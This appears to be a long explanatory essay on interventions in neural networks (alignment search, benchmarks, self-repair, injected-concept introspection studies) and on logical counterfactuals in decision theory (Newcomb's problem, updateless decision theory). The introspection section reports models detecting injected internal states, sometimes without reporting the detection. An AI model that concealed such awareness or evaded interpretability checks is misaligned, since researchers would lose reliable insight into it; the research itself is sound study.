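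Distributed alignment search rotates the list of numbers in a layer, as one would rotate the axes of a graph. It swaps some of the new coordinates between two runs, rotates back, and lets the network continue. Training adjusts the rotation so that the altered network matches the altered algorithm as often as possible.

*MIB* is a benchmark for comparing such methods. In its causal-variable track, researchers specify where a variable is and how to read it, and the benchmark scores the result on new pairs of inputs. It leaves out inputs that the network gets wrong without any intervention.

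One of the variables is the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question. Suppose the right answer is the fourth option in one question and the second in another. If we copy the position from the second question into the first, the network should give the letter of the first question's second option. We can label the options in the two questions with different letters to distinguish copying the position from copying the answer's letter.

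The table gives the accuracy in the best layer of Llama 3.1 8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters.

| Variable | Distributed alignment search | Selected neurons | Selected autoencoder features | Whole state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the right answer | 91% | 73% | 65% | 68% |
| Continent of a city | 83% | 80% | 72% | 62% |
| Country of a city | 64% | 59% | 57% | 53% |
| Carry in two-digit addition | 65% | 58% | 55% | 45% |

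Autoencoder features come from a second network, trained to represent the first network's state using a few entries from a large dictionary. These features did no better than plain neurons. Distributed alignment search did best, which isn't surprising, because it was the only method that used the proposed algorithm to construct its features and not just to select them.

The last column gives the results of copying the entire state at some point in the text. This scores 100% for the answer letter, because the state already contains the answer by the later layers. It scores much lower for the position, which has to change while the letters stay the same.

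The results for the carry were weak, and no better than chance in the smaller Gemma 2 model. Mueller and colleagues suggest that these networks may not use a carry, or may encode it in a way that a rotation can't isolate. A low score is consistent with either explanation.

Newer methods have raised some of the scores. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that entries using non-linear methods improved substantially on the causal-variable track. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) describes a method that learns its features without the proposed algorithm and outperforms earlier methods of that kind on the multiple-choice and city tasks.

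### Different algorithms for different inputs

In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) ask how to interpret a score of 70%, which could mean that the proposed algorithm is mostly right or completely misleading.

In one experiment, GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model, was trained to add three numbers from 1 to 10. Up to layer 4, each of the three numbers could be found separately. By layer 11, only the total was left. In between, no partial sum fitted perfectly, but the sum of the first two numbers fitted better than the others, probably because the model processes the second number with access to the first but not the third.

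Pîslar and colleagues therefore let the algorithm depend on the input. A combined model might add the first two numbers first if the first number is at most 3, the last two first if it is between 4 and 6, and all three at once if it is larger. Adding all three at once is always accurate because it specifies no intermediate steps, so they measure how many inputs a combined model can explain without that option.

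In a second task, GPT-2 evaluated logical formulas with 64 possible inputs. A single algorithm predicted the result of every intervention for up to half of the inputs, while two of the combined models did so for 75% and 88%. However, Pîslar and colleagues used the intervention results to decide which algorithm to assign to each input. The figures show that such a division exists, but don't explain why the network would treat one input differently from another.

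If a network does work this way, the intervention "set the sum of the first two numbers to 7" is well defined only for inputs where the network computes that sum.

### Maps that make every algorithm fit

A rotation is only one way to translate a network's state into the variables of an algorithm. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, considered what happens if we allow any reversible map of each layer. They make five assumptions:

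- The possible inputs can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, as all finite texts can.
- Different inputs always produce different states in every layer, so the network never loses information about its input.
- For every layer and every possible output, some state of that layer leads to that output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the steps of the algorithm.
- The network solves the task, so it gives the same outputs as the algorithm.

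They prove that under these assumptions, any algorithm for the task is an abstraction of any network that solves it, meaning that some map makes every interchange intervention succeed.

Suppose we copy part of a layer's translated state from one run into another. Under the second assumption, the copied part can contain a complete record of the input it came from, and the rest can contain a record of the other input. No ordinary run produces this combination, so we can choose what the map translates it back into. Under the third assumption, some state leads to the output the algorithm predicts, so we choose that state. The map is then a lookup table with one entry for each intervention, like the programs that Ibeling and Icard used to prove their logic complete.

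Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps. Their first task was a version of the equality test above, with lists of numbers instead of bits. With rotations, accuracy fell sharply in the network's third layer for two of the three algorithms they tried, but with non-linear maps it was close to perfect in every layer. They even got more than 80% accuracy with a network that had random weights and couldn't do the task. The theorem doesn't cover that case, because such a network violates the fifth assumption.

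The second task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is Mary. The proposed algorithm has a variable for whether the giver is the first or second person named, and reversing its value should change the answer to John. The researchers used the Pythia language models, which come in several sizes.

| Pythia models | Learned the task? | Accuracy of the non-linear map |
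|---|---|---|
| 31 and 70 million parameters, random weights | no | perfect |
| 31 and 70 million parameters, fully trained | no | lower |
| 160 and 410 million parameters, random weights | no | perfect |
| 410 million parameters, fully trained | yes | nearly perfect |

In the largest of these models, the most complex map was nearly perfect from the start of training, although the model did not begin to learn the task until about step 3,000. Rotations came close to perfect only once training had finished.

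High accuracy alone doesn't show that a network uses an algorithm, because a flexible enough map can perform the algorithm's computation itself, as a contrived reading of the cells could in the Game of Life.

### Which maps help to predict behaviour

In reply, Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem and don't try to rule out the strange maps. If a map lets us control the network exactly as the algorithm predicts, they are willing to say that the network implements the algorithm. But they argue that such a claim can be true without explaining anything. We usually want to know what a network will do with inputs we haven't tried, or after further training, and a map that works like a lookup table doesn't help us predict either.

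Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a child who can tell whether two pairs of pictures match in the same way, such as two identical shapes and two identical faces. If the child compares the pictures in each pair and then compares the results, the same skill should work for arrows that point up or down. If it fails with arrows, the child had at best a narrower skill. A map between a network and an algorithm is explanatory if it passes this kind of test, and they suggest that rotations may often pass because rotations stay close to the way networks encode information.

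One of Sutter and colleagues' own experiments supports this reply. A map they trained on sentences with some names had low accuracy on sentences with other names. If the map had found how the network represents the order of the names, it should have worked for new names too.

Geiger and colleagues also say that Sutter's team couldn't learn the required maps in practice. That is true of only one algorithm, which copies the first object of the equality task and computes the answer from there, and its accuracy stayed around 50%. The maps for the other algorithms could be learned, often almost perfectly, so the difficulty of learning them won't rule out the bad ones.

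Testing on new inputs is a better safeguard, but it doesn't give us a general rule for which maps to allow. How far a map has to generalise depends on what we want to predict. So if a function has several instances, whether part of a network counts as one can depend on the range of inputs we care about.

### When other components compensate

Even if researchers have found the right component, removing it may change the output less than they expect. To remove, or ablate, a component, they usually replace its output with zeros, an average, or its output for another text. In 2022, Kevin Wang and colleagues noticed that when they ablated components of GPT-2 small, other parts of the model seemed to take over their role. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues found the same thing in a language model with 7 billion parameters.

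McGrath and colleagues measured how much each layer contributed directly to the model's preferred next word, and how much support for that word fell when they removed the layer. For most texts and layers, the fall was smaller than the direct contribution. One would expect it to be at least as large, because later layers also use what the removed layer computed. In one example, when they removed the output of attention layer 18, attention layer 20 contributed more than before, and other layers that normally reduced support for the word reduced it less.

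Engineers add duplicates and votes to a system on purpose, but nobody had designed this network to compensate. Its training didn't even include dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network and so favors networks with spares. The compensation was incomplete. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found the same pattern in a Pythia model, where removing many of the later layers' attention heads, the components that move information from one word to another, led to partial repair.

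In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) returned to the sentence about Mary and John. In GPT-2 small, three attention heads normally write the name "Mary" to the output. The model's score for "Mary" exceeds its score for "John" by 2.57, and removing all three heads changes this lead by only 0.28. Eight other heads make up for most of the loss.

To find backup heads, Gong and colleagues measured the effect of removing each head, first with the three main heads in place and then without them, and ranked the heads by the difference. This ranking puts a random one of the eight known backups above a random other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that uses only the intact network. When they held the identified heads at their normal outputs, removing the main heads did far more damage, which shows that the compensation passes through the identified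 heads.

### Backups or counterweights

Gong and colleagues describe the eight heads as dormant backups that become active when the main heads fail. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that nothing needs to become active, because some components always counteract a main component in proportion to its strength, and this counteraction disappears when the main component does.

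Removing the main component can't distinguish these explanations, as an invented example shows. Suppose it adds 10 to the score for the right answer.

| Other component | Score with the main component intact | Main component halved | Main component removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterweight that always subtracts 40% of what the main component adds | 10 − 4 = 6 | 5 − 2 = 3 | 0 |
| Backup that adds 4 only if the main component is gone | 10 | 5 | 4 |

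In both cases, removing a component worth 10 lowers the score by only 6, but halving it lowers the score by 3 in the first case and 5 in the second.

Ahmad and colleagues therefore varied the strength of the main component instead of just removing it. They asked four language models whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for more than half of the effect on the verdict. The researchers varied each neuron between its normal value and its value for the opposite statement, and measured what 81 later components contributed.

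For 68 of the 81 components, the contribution changed roughly linearly with the strength of the main neurons. Of these, 52 were counterweights and 16 reinforced the main neurons. Lines fitted to three settings predicted the contributions at two others, with a typical error of 9% of the component's range. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed the same pattern, and all seven were counterweights.

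This is better evidence about the mechanism than Gong and colleagues' comparison, which covers only two settings, with and without the main heads. It also counts against an older explanation, that networks compensate by automatically rescaling their numbers. Ahmad and colleagues found that rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked. But they tested only the names task and one true-or-false task, and the three heads that didn't follow the pattern could still be backups.

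On either explanation, the intervention is well defined, but its result doesn't measure how much a component contributes in an ordinary run. Compensation can also make an interchange intervention fail even when researchers have found a real variable. If other heads independently work out the name "Mary" from the text, they are further instances of the same function, and overwriting only the main heads is like overriding `f(3)` and leaving `3 + 3 + 3` alone.

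### When a model reports the intervention

An earlier section described a program that tries to change its variable `x` to detect whether someone is holding it fixed. Language models can sometimes detect interventions on their internal state too. In experiments at Anthropic in 2025, described in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Lindsey added the pattern of activity for a concept to a model's internal state and asked whether the model noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected the most injections and reported none when there was nothing to detect. Some versions trained with less emphasis on harmlessness and honesty often reported injections that hadn't happened.

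Other researchers have since repeated the experiment with different models:

- *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports tests with 500 concepts, each injected 100 times.
- Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, altered the internal state for an earlier part of the conversation and asked about it afterwards.
- *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) tested models that also process images, and asked them to distinguish an injected concept from one in the picture.

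| Experiment | Injections detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* | 38.2% | 0% |
| Pearson-Vogel and colleagues, Qwen 32B, ordinary prompt | 0.3% | not stated |
| The same model after reading that AI introspection is possible | 39.9% | 0.6 percentage points higher |
| *Did I See It or Think It?*, Gemma 3 27B | 44.7% | 0.3% |

The averages combine very different detection rates for individual concepts. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, the model detected 55 of the 500 concepts at least 90% of the time and never detected 63. It did well with garlic and thunderstorms, but missed both abstract concepts, such as irony and karma, and concrete ones, such as pillows and mirrors.

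Noticing an injection is easier than identifying it. Gemma detected 44.7% of the injected concepts but correctly named only 34.7% as thoughts without also claiming to have seen them. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) found that Qwen and Llama models often noticed an injection but guessed the wrong concept, often apples. Neither model raised a false alarm, but there were only 30 control trials for Qwen and 50 for Llama, so the true false-alarm rates could still be almost 10% and 6%.

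*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* also asked the models about false claims, to test whether disturbing a model just makes it more likely to say yes. This tendency didn't account for the detections, so the reports do depend on the injection. But they don't show that a model can reliably describe its own state, since the models missed more than half of the injections in all these experiments.

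The detection rates also don't apply to interchange interventions, which copy values from ordinary runs. An injection instead adds a pattern at a strength the researcher chooses, which may be easier to notice.

If a model detects the intervention, its output depends on both the new value and the intervention itself, as in the program that checks `x`. A model may also detect an intervention without reporting it. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found clear signs of detection in Qwen's middle layers even when Qwen answered that nothing had happened. Those signs faded before they reached the output.

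## Replacing an agent's code inside a program of its world

Researchers overwrite values in a network from outside it. An agent inside a larger program can similarly ask what the whole program would return if the agent's own part returned something else. One way to answer is to replace the agent's code with code that makes the choice in question, then run the result. This usually gives a definite answer, but the answer depends on how much of the program we replace.

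### Newcomb's problem as a program

A world program computes an outcome and contains an agent's decision procedure. Slepnev's *What a reduction of “could” could look like* (2010) describes one made of two Python functions. `agent()` returns a number that stands for an action, and `world()` calls `agent()` and returns a payoff. Neither function uses randomness, and `agent()` can read the source code of both. The challenge is to write an `agent()` that gets as high a payoff as possible in many different worlds, without knowing the code of `world()` in advance.

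Slepnev's example is Newcomb's problem, a puzzle that the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. You are offered a transparent box that contains $1,000 and an opaque box that contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. You can take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). A predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if it expected you to one-box, and left it empty if it expected you to two-box.

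In the program, 1 stands for one-boxing and 2 for two-boxing:

```
def world():
    box1 = 1000
    box2 = 0 if agent() == 2 else 1000000
    if agent() == 2:
        return box1 + box2
    return box2
```

The first call to `agent()` is the prediction, and the second is the choice. Since `agent()` takes no inputs, both calls return the same number, so the predictor is never wrong.

### Replacing the calls with a constant

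To find out what an action would lead to, we can replace every call to `agent()` with the number for that action and run the program. If we replace both calls with 1, the opaque box contains the million and the program returns 1,000,000. If we replace both with 2, the box is empty and the program returns 1,000, so one-boxing is better by $999,000.

This creates no contradiction, because a program with the number 2 in both places is an ordinary program. It describes a world with a different agent and a matching predictor. By contrast, if `agent()` in fact returns 1, the statement "`agent()` returns 2" is false in the same way as "three squared is 10", and in ordinary logic any statement follows from it.

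Slepnev's own agent looks for proofs of what would follow from each of its possible outputs, without replacing any code. When a reader asked what this adds to the simpler method of replacing the calls, Slepnev answered "Admittedly, not much", but made an exception for the case where the world program calls a second function, `agent2()`, that provably returns the same value as `agent()`.

### A predictor with different code

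Nesov (2010), in *Controlling Constant Programs*, built this exception into Newcomb's problem. The program `world2()` is the same as `world()`, except that the predictor's line calls `agent2()`:

```
box2 = 0 if agent2() == 2 else 1000000
```

`agent2()` gives the same output as `agent()`, but its code may look nothing like the agent's. The table shows what `world2()` returns for each combination of outputs.

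| | `agent()` returns 1 | `agent()` returns 2 |
|---|---|---|
| `agent2()` returns 1 | 1,000,000 | 1,001,000 |
| `agent2()` returns 2 | 0 | 1,000 |

If we replace both functions, we compare the top left cell with the bottom right, and one-boxing wins as before. If we replace only the call to `agent()`, we stay in one row, and the ranking reverses. In the top row, where the prediction is one-boxing, one-boxing gives 1,000,000 and two-boxing gives 1,001,000. Two-boxing also wins by 1,000 in the bottom row.

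An agent that compares payoffs within a row will therefore take both boxes. Since `agent2()` always matches it, the agent gets 1,000. With the real `agent()` and `agent2()`, `world2()` can't return the 1,001,000 that made two-boxing look attractive in the top row.

Nesov gives a third version, `world3(action)`, in which the agent's choice is an explicit input and the prediction still comes from `agent2()`. The problem hasn't changed, but this version can mislead readers into thinking that the agent controls only the input. Nesov recommends passing `agent()` to `world3` as its input, ignoring where the parts were joined, and working out from scratch what depends on the agent. Nesov concludes that a problem statement shouldn't specify how the outcome depends on the decision, and that one should instead infer this from the definitions of the agent and the world.

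Calls to `agent()` don't reliably show where the world program depends on the agent's choice. We could paste the code of `agent()` into `world()`, or write the agent's own move as a call to a third equivalent function, `agent3()`. A search for calls to `agent()` would then find nothing to replace, although the payoff would depend on the agent's choice as much as before. Nesov's argument is convincing on this point, but it leaves open how to recognise instances of the agent, and there is no general method for deciding whether two programs behave the same way.

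### Changing all instances together

In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) likewise hold that any agent considering an action should imagine that every instance of its decision process selects that action.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma between identical programs, a causal decision theorist treats the twin's move as fixed and concludes that defecting always yields 1 more than cooperating. This comparison includes cases where one twin cooperates and the other defects, which can't happen when both run the same deterministic code.

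The right choice can also depend on when someone edits the code. Soares and Fallenstein agree that a programmer who can change one agent after the copying and before the game should make it defect. A programmer who writes the code before the copying should make the agents cooperate. Similarly, in the compiled factorial, a change to the source code reached every copy, but a later change to one copy affected only that copy.

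An agent that follows causal decision theory sees the same difference. Before the copying, it would rewrite itself to cooperate, because both copies would inherit the change and it would get 2 instead of 1. After the copying, it would have the same goals but wouldn't rewrite itself, because the change would affect only one player and it regards its twin's decision about rewriting as independent of its own.

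The opponent that copies the agent's move 80% of the time fits into a world program too:

```
me = agent()
if random() < 0.8:
    opponent = agent()
else:
    opponent = opposite(agent())
```

Here we replace all the calls to `agent()` and leave the random draw alone. In Soares and Fallenstein's diagram, the agent's algorithm and a random variable X both have arrows to the opponent's move, but only the algorithm has an arrow to the agent's move. If the opponent copies the agent's move with probability q and otherwise makes the opposite move, cooperating has an expected payoff of 2q and defecting has an expected payoff of q + 3(1 − q) = 3 − 2q. Cooperating is better if q is above 75%.

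Soares and Fallenstein point out that producing such a diagram from a description of the world is harder than finding perfect copies.

### The case for changing only the action

*When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal, 2026) defends causal decision theory using predictors that could actually exist. Suppose a predictor is right with probability R, whichever choice people make. Someone who treats their choice as evidence about the prediction expects $1,000,000 × R from one-boxing and $1,000 + $1,000,000 × (1 − R) from two-boxing. If R is 90%, that is $900,000 against $101,000. One-boxing has the higher expected payoff for any R above 50.05%, so a predictor only slightly better than chance can create the conflict with causal decision theory.

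Such a predictor can work from statistics about groups. Neal imagines a town settled by Norwegians and Italians, who differ in religion, diet and reading. The predictor might look at church membership lists, library loans or bowling scores, and it is right 80% of the time. By the time you choose, it has already filled the opaque box or left it empty, and your choice can't change that. Whatever the probability that the box is full, taking both boxes gets you $1,000 more than taking only the opaque one.

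Neal adds that if you knew exactly how your habits were connected to the prediction, taking both boxes would clearly be right. Since this is true for every possible connection, Neal reasons, taking both boxes should also be right if you don't know which connection is real. The philosopher Arif Ahmed, whom Neal quotes, rejects this kind of step. Before you learn the connection, your choice is still evidence about what is in the box, so your problem is different from the one you would face afterwards.

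The town is an easy case for code replacement. A world program for it would compute the prediction from library loans or bowling scores, and the predictor's code would not compute your choice. Unless the predictor's data came from people who reason exactly as you do, replacing every instance of your decision procedure would change only your own action, so two-boxing wins under either method.

At the other extreme, Neal accepts one-boxing if the predictor simulates your thoughts, because you can't tell whether you are the person or the simulation. The function `agent2()` always gets the agent's answer, but it may do so without running anything like the agent's thoughts, so it doesn't fit either description well.

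Changing only the action also has a practical advantage. MacDermott and colleagues explain that one could in principle learn its effects by randomly assigning actions to similar agents in the same situation, provided the predictor cannot foresee the assignments. They know of no experiment that would, even in principle, reveal the effects of changing what an algorithm outputs everywhere.

### Replacing more than an action

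Other proposals replace the agent's whole policy (a rule that gives an action for every possible observation), its source code, or the decision theory it follows. Suppose the agent in `world2()` one-boxes, and we ask what would have happened if it had two-boxed.

| Replaced | Held fixed | Is the supposed world consistent? | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's action | The prediction | The program runs, but `agent2()` no longer matches the agent | 1,001,000 |
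| The output of every instance | The rest of the program | Yes, if we put in different code; no, if the old code has to give the new output | 1,000 |
| The policy in every instance | The rest of the program, but not what the agent observes | The same as for outputs | 1,000 |
| The source code and the history behind it | The rule that code determines output | Yes, but the past may be very different | 1,000, if the rest of the world is similar |
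| The agent's function, by a similar one in all linked processes | Whatever the agent doesn't have to forget | Yes, by requirement | 1,000 |
| The agent's decision theory | The agent's background and the model's equations | Yes | Depends on how much the prediction changes |

### Choosing a whole policy

In `world2()`, the agent observes nothing before it chooses, so replacing its policy is the same as replacing its output. The difference appears when both boxes are transparent. The predictor now puts in the million if it expects the agent to one-box on seeing it. With a perfect predictor, there are four policies:

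| If the box is full | If the box is empty | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| take one | take one | 1,000,000 |
| take one | take both | 1,000,000 |
| take both | take one | 0 |
| take both | take both | 1,000 |

An agent that sees the million and replaces only its action compares $1,000,000 with $1,001,000 and takes both boxes. But a perfect predictor would have left the box empty for such an agent. For a predictor that is right 99% of the time, MacDermott and colleagues calculate that always taking both boxes pays $11,000 on average, while taking both only if the million is missing pays $990,010.

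The agent has to choose its policy as if it hadn't yet seen the box, which can seem perverse when it can see the million. Soares and Fallenstein defend this kind of reasoning with a blackmail case. A researcher who can predict an agent's behaviour will release a damaging computer virus only if sure the agent would pay to deactivate it. An agent whose policy is to refuse, even after seeing the virus, never gets blackmailed. It acts as if it couldn't tell whether it was really seeing the virus or was only part of the researcher's prediction. An agent in front of a full transparent box can reason the same way.

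The predictor's rule needs careful wording. Suppose the predictor fills the box if it expects the agent to one-box, and the rule doesn't specify what the agent sees. An agent that takes both boxes when the million is there and one-boxes when it is missing would then make every prediction false. This is again the loop x := 1 − y and y := x, which has no solution. MacDermott and colleagues avoid it by making the prediction depend on the agent's policy instead of its action.

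Replacing an agent's whole policy doesn't by itself change the policies of other instances of that agent. MacDermott and colleagues consider a version of causal decision theory that chooses policies. It one-boxes in both versions of Newcomb's problem because the prediction depends on the policy, but it still defects against an identical twin because changing one agent's policy has no causal effect on the other's.

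### If the agent had been different code

*Two Alternatives to Logical Counterfactuals* (Taylor, 2020) starts with a robot that learns its source code is A and then takes action X. Later it simulates A and finds that A outputs X. The robot still thinks it could have taken action Y, but if it imagines A returning Y, it imagines something logically impossible.

Taylor's solution is that if the robot had taken Y, its source code would have been different, perhaps B, and it would have seen B when it looked. Taylor calls this policy-dependent source code. This hypothetical world contains no contradiction, so one can reason about it as far as one likes.

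Most models of decision-making assume that what an agent observes depends only on what it has done so far. Replacing the agent's code means giving up this assumption, because what the robot sees when it reads its code depends on what it would do afterwards.

Abram Demski objected in the comments that this only moves the difficulty further back, because the robot's code being B may conflict with the process that led its programmers to write A. Taylor replied that this process would have been different too, and that one has to keep going back until reaching something that could have been otherwise, such as a random event or the initial state of the universe.

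Demski's other objection is harder to answer. Suppose an agent has repeatedly chosen between left, which always gave a reward of 10, and right, which always gave 5. It has learned to go left. To consider going right, it has to imagine a world in which something with its history goes right anyway. The most likely world of that kind might be one where such choices are rare and going right gives 100. The agent would then go right for a reason that has nothing to do with the choice it faces.

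Demski also sketched how this could happen repeatedly. Suppose an agent's code contains an exception that makes it go right, after the first ten turns, whenever it has gone right at most a tenth of the time. If the worlds that produce such agents vary a lot, some will give far higher rewards than the real one. The real agent might then be led to copy the exception whenever it applied, and so never learn to go left more than about 90% of the time. Demski presented this as a possibility and admitted that it was far from obvious.

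Taylor answered that other approaches have a similar problem, since it is even stranger to imagine that an agent that always picks the better option would pick the worse one with the same code. That is a reasonable reply to someone who wants to keep the code fixed, but it doesn't help the agent that goes right for the wrong reason. We could try to keep the imagined world close to the real one by adding a single special case to A, so that it returns Y only in this situation, but Taylor warns that some ways of doing this are "stupid" and that an environment could punish an agent for them. Taylor considers the theory unfinished but more promising than reasoning about impossible worlds.

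### A consistent world for each choice

Leong (2019), in *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals*, also wants every choice to come with a consistent world, and criticises both usual methods. Changing only the action produces someone who has been a defector all along and then magically cooperates. Changing the output of every instance removes that mismatch but assumes that a function f returns b when it actually returns a. Leong would instead find a different function that returns b and is otherwise similar to f, then put it into every process linked to the agent's decision.

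We did something like this when we replaced `agent()` and `agent2()` with constants, although a constant isn't very similar to most agents. Leong leaves open which similarities matter.

Sometimes only one choice is consistent with what the agent knows. If you see the million in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem and the predictor is perfect, you are certain to take only one box. To make this a real decision, Leong erases your knowledge of what you will choose, and with it your knowledge that the box is full. Two consistent worlds remain. In one you see the million and take one box, and in the other you see an empty box, take both and get $1,000.

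We can erase too much about the agent. Leong adds a second choice, in which one-boxers take either $1,000 or $2,000 and two-boxers take either nothing or $10 million. If we forget that the agent wants money, some one-boxers take $1,000 and others take $2,000, so one-boxing no longer has a single payoff. Leong solves this by choosing a policy for all the decisions at once. The best policy is to two-box and then take the $10 million, which gives $10,001,000, while the best policy that starts with one-boxing gives $1,002,000.

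Leong's worlds are consistent because Leong accepts a choice of what to erase only if it leaves a consistent world. But more than one choice may pass this test, and Leong has only an informal method for choosing among them. Leong also starts from a causal model that already identifies the agent, which avoids the problem of finding the agent among the atoms.

### Setting the decision theory

Sjölander treats an agent's decision theory as an ordinary variable, D, in a structural causal model. In the model of Newcomb's problem, D influences both the agent's action and the prediction. Other factors that the predictor uses, such as age and education, can influence all three. The action has no effect on the prediction, which comes first.

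We can then set D for a whole population, for example by teaching everyone the same theory, and compare the average payoffs. Let x be the money in the transparent box and z the money that may be in the opaque one. Causal decision theorists always take both boxes. Evidential decision theorists, who treat their choice as evidence of what was predicted, always take only the opaque box if the predictor is accurate enough. Let Δ be how much more often the predictor predicts two-boxing when D is set to the causal theory instead of the evidential one. Switching everyone from the evidential theory to the causal one gains x per person and loses zΔ on average, so the causal theory does better if Δ is less than x/z.

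With prizes of $1,000 and $1,000,000, people taught the evidential theory earn more on average than people taught the causal theory if teaching the causal theory changes the prediction for more than one person in a thousand.

This intervention is as well defined as switching on a sprinkler by hand, and the resulting world satisfies all the remaining equations. However, a teacher can use it to decide which theory to promote, which is a different question from what someone in front of the boxes should do. If we instead set the action in the same model, two-boxing gains x.

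The size of Δ depends on how the predictor works. If a predictor used only age and education, changing everyone's decision theory wouldn't change its predictions, so Δ would be 0. Neal's predictor would be similar if it used only library loans and bowling scores from before the change. Sjölander suggests that eye movements, body language or neural activity might reveal the change, in which case Δ could be large.

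Sjölander includes the arrow from D to the prediction as part of the problem, which is what Nesov warned against. To justify the same arrow in a model of `world2()`, someone would have to show, by comparing the code of `agent()` and `agent2()`, that their outputs always match.

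## Using proofs to find what a changed output would affect

An agent could itself compare the code of `agent()` and `agent2()` by searching for proofs of sentences of the form "if A() = a, then E() = o", where A is the agent's program, a is an action, E is the world program (the agent's environment) and o is an outcome. It does this instead of editing the world program. This is the proof-based version of updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. In UDT, an agent asks what would follow if its algorithm as a whole gave a certain output.

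Soares and Fallenstein give this algorithm:

1. List the possible outcomes from best to worst.
2. Take each outcome o in turn, and for each one go through all the actions a.
3. If Peano arithmetic (PA) proves "if A() = a, then E() = o", return a and stop.
4. If the whole search finds nothing, return the action that comes first in the alphabet.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma between identical programs, E calls A once for each player and returns the first player's payoff. With C for cooperating and D for defecting, the search goes as follows:

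| Sentence | Provable? |
|---|---|
| If A() = C, then E() = 3 | No, because both players cooperate and the payoff is 2 |
| If A() = D, then E() = 3 | No, because both players defect and the payoff is 1 |
| If A() = C, then E() = 2 | Yes, so the algorithm returns C |

The search in step 3 may never end, so Soares and Fallenstein give the algorithm a halting oracle, an imaginary device that can tell whether any ordinary program halts. They offer the algorithm as a definition of the best choice and don't expect anyone to run it. Slepnev's earlier agent could run on a real computer because it searched only proofs up to a maximum length.

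### No list of copies

The algorithm never has to locate the agent inside E. If the second player runs different code that provably gives the same output as A, PA proves the same three-line result, because "if A() = C, then the other player returns C" is one of the steps. According to Soares and Fallenstein, the hard part is identifying all the copies and variants of A, and the proof has to do this. Nobody has to list them or decide where one copy ends and the next begins.

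How someone wrote E also doesn't matter. A commenter on *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (Slepnev, 2011) points out that if we replace the world program with a provably equivalent one, the agent can prove the equivalence and choose as before. This is an advantage over interventions on variables, whose results can change when a programmer stores a value instead of recomputing it.

However, the method covers only connections that PA can prove. If the outcome is random, an action may not imply any single outcome. Some provable connections are also not the ones we might expect. Soares and Fallenstein describe a game in which a person and a UDT agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets their own number in dollars, and otherwise both get nothing. The person has heard that UDT agents are excellent predictors, so they write 9 and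 expect the agent to write 1. The agent can simulate the person and prove that the person writes 9 whatever A returns, so its best reply is 1. Soares and Fallenstein find it uncomfortable that the better predictor ends up with less money.

### A false antecedent implies everything

In ordinary logic, "if P, then Q" is false only when P is true and Q is false. So if P is false, the sentence is true for any Q, and if PA can prove that P is false, it can prove the sentence too.

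Soares and Fallenstein consider using the algorithm to find the best action for an agent whose program always returns Low. The available actions are High, Med and Low, with payoffs of 3, 2 and 1. The search begins with the payoff 3. If it tries Med before High, it looks for a proof of "if A() = Med, then E() = 3". PA can prove that A() isn't Med, so it can also prove this statement. The algorithm then recommends Med, whose actual payoff is 2.

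There is also a valid proof that High yields 3, but the search stops before reaching it. An override avoids this problem. If we replace the agent's code with "return Med" and run E, we get 2.

Such sentences can be true without being useful, as an example in the comments on Slepnev's 2010 post shows. An agent receives 1,000 if it returns 1, and 5 otherwise. Someone tells the agent that if it returns 1, it will receive 1, and if it returns 2, it will receive 5. The agent believes this and returns 2. Both statements are now true, the first because the agent didn't return 1.

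### When the agent searches for proofs about itself

The algorithm does much better when A is the algorithm itself, searching for proofs about its own output. A then has to contain a description of itself, which it can do without circularity by including instructions for building its own text. It can't include a complete quotation of that text, because the quotation alone would be as long as the program.

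Let `fill(t)` be a function that takes a text `t` with a blank in it and writes a quotation of `t` in the blank. Now let `t` be the text

search for proofs about the program fill(\_\_)

Applying `fill` to this text gives the program

search for proofs about the program fill("search for proofs about the program fill(\_\_)")

When this program works out the part beginning with `fill`, it gets its own complete text. Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that this is possible. For any computable procedure that takes a program's text as input, there is a program that does what the procedure would do if given that program's own text.

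Suppose PA proved that such an agent doesn't take some action a. PA would then also prove that if the agent takes a, it gets the best outcome on the list. Since the search starts with the best outcome, the agent would return either a or another action it reached earlier for which PA proves the same thing. If PA proves only true statements, the agent can't return a. If it returns another action, it gets the best outcome, because the "if" part of the proved sentence is true. So either the agent gets the best outcome or PA can't rule out any of its actions, in which case no proof from a false antecedent can mislead it.

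The agent that always returns Low isn't protected in this way, because a mistaken recommendation of Med doesn't make it return Med. Slepnev likewise warned that an agent reasoning about a *different* agent in this way "will fail miserably". Taylor argues more broadly that an observer with more computing power may be able to prove what an agent will do even when the agent itself can't. The two would then disagree about which implications are meaningful, which makes it hard for one agent to judge another's choice.

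### Taking five dollars instead of ten

The order of the search matters a great deal. In *UDT with Known Search Order*, Benson-Tilsen (2014) considers an agent that first finds a provable payoff for every action, then takes the action with the highest one. The agent can take $5 or $10. For the $5, it first tries to prove a payoff of 5, but for the $10, it tries to prove a payoff of 0 before trying 10. Peano Arithmetic can prove these facts about the search.

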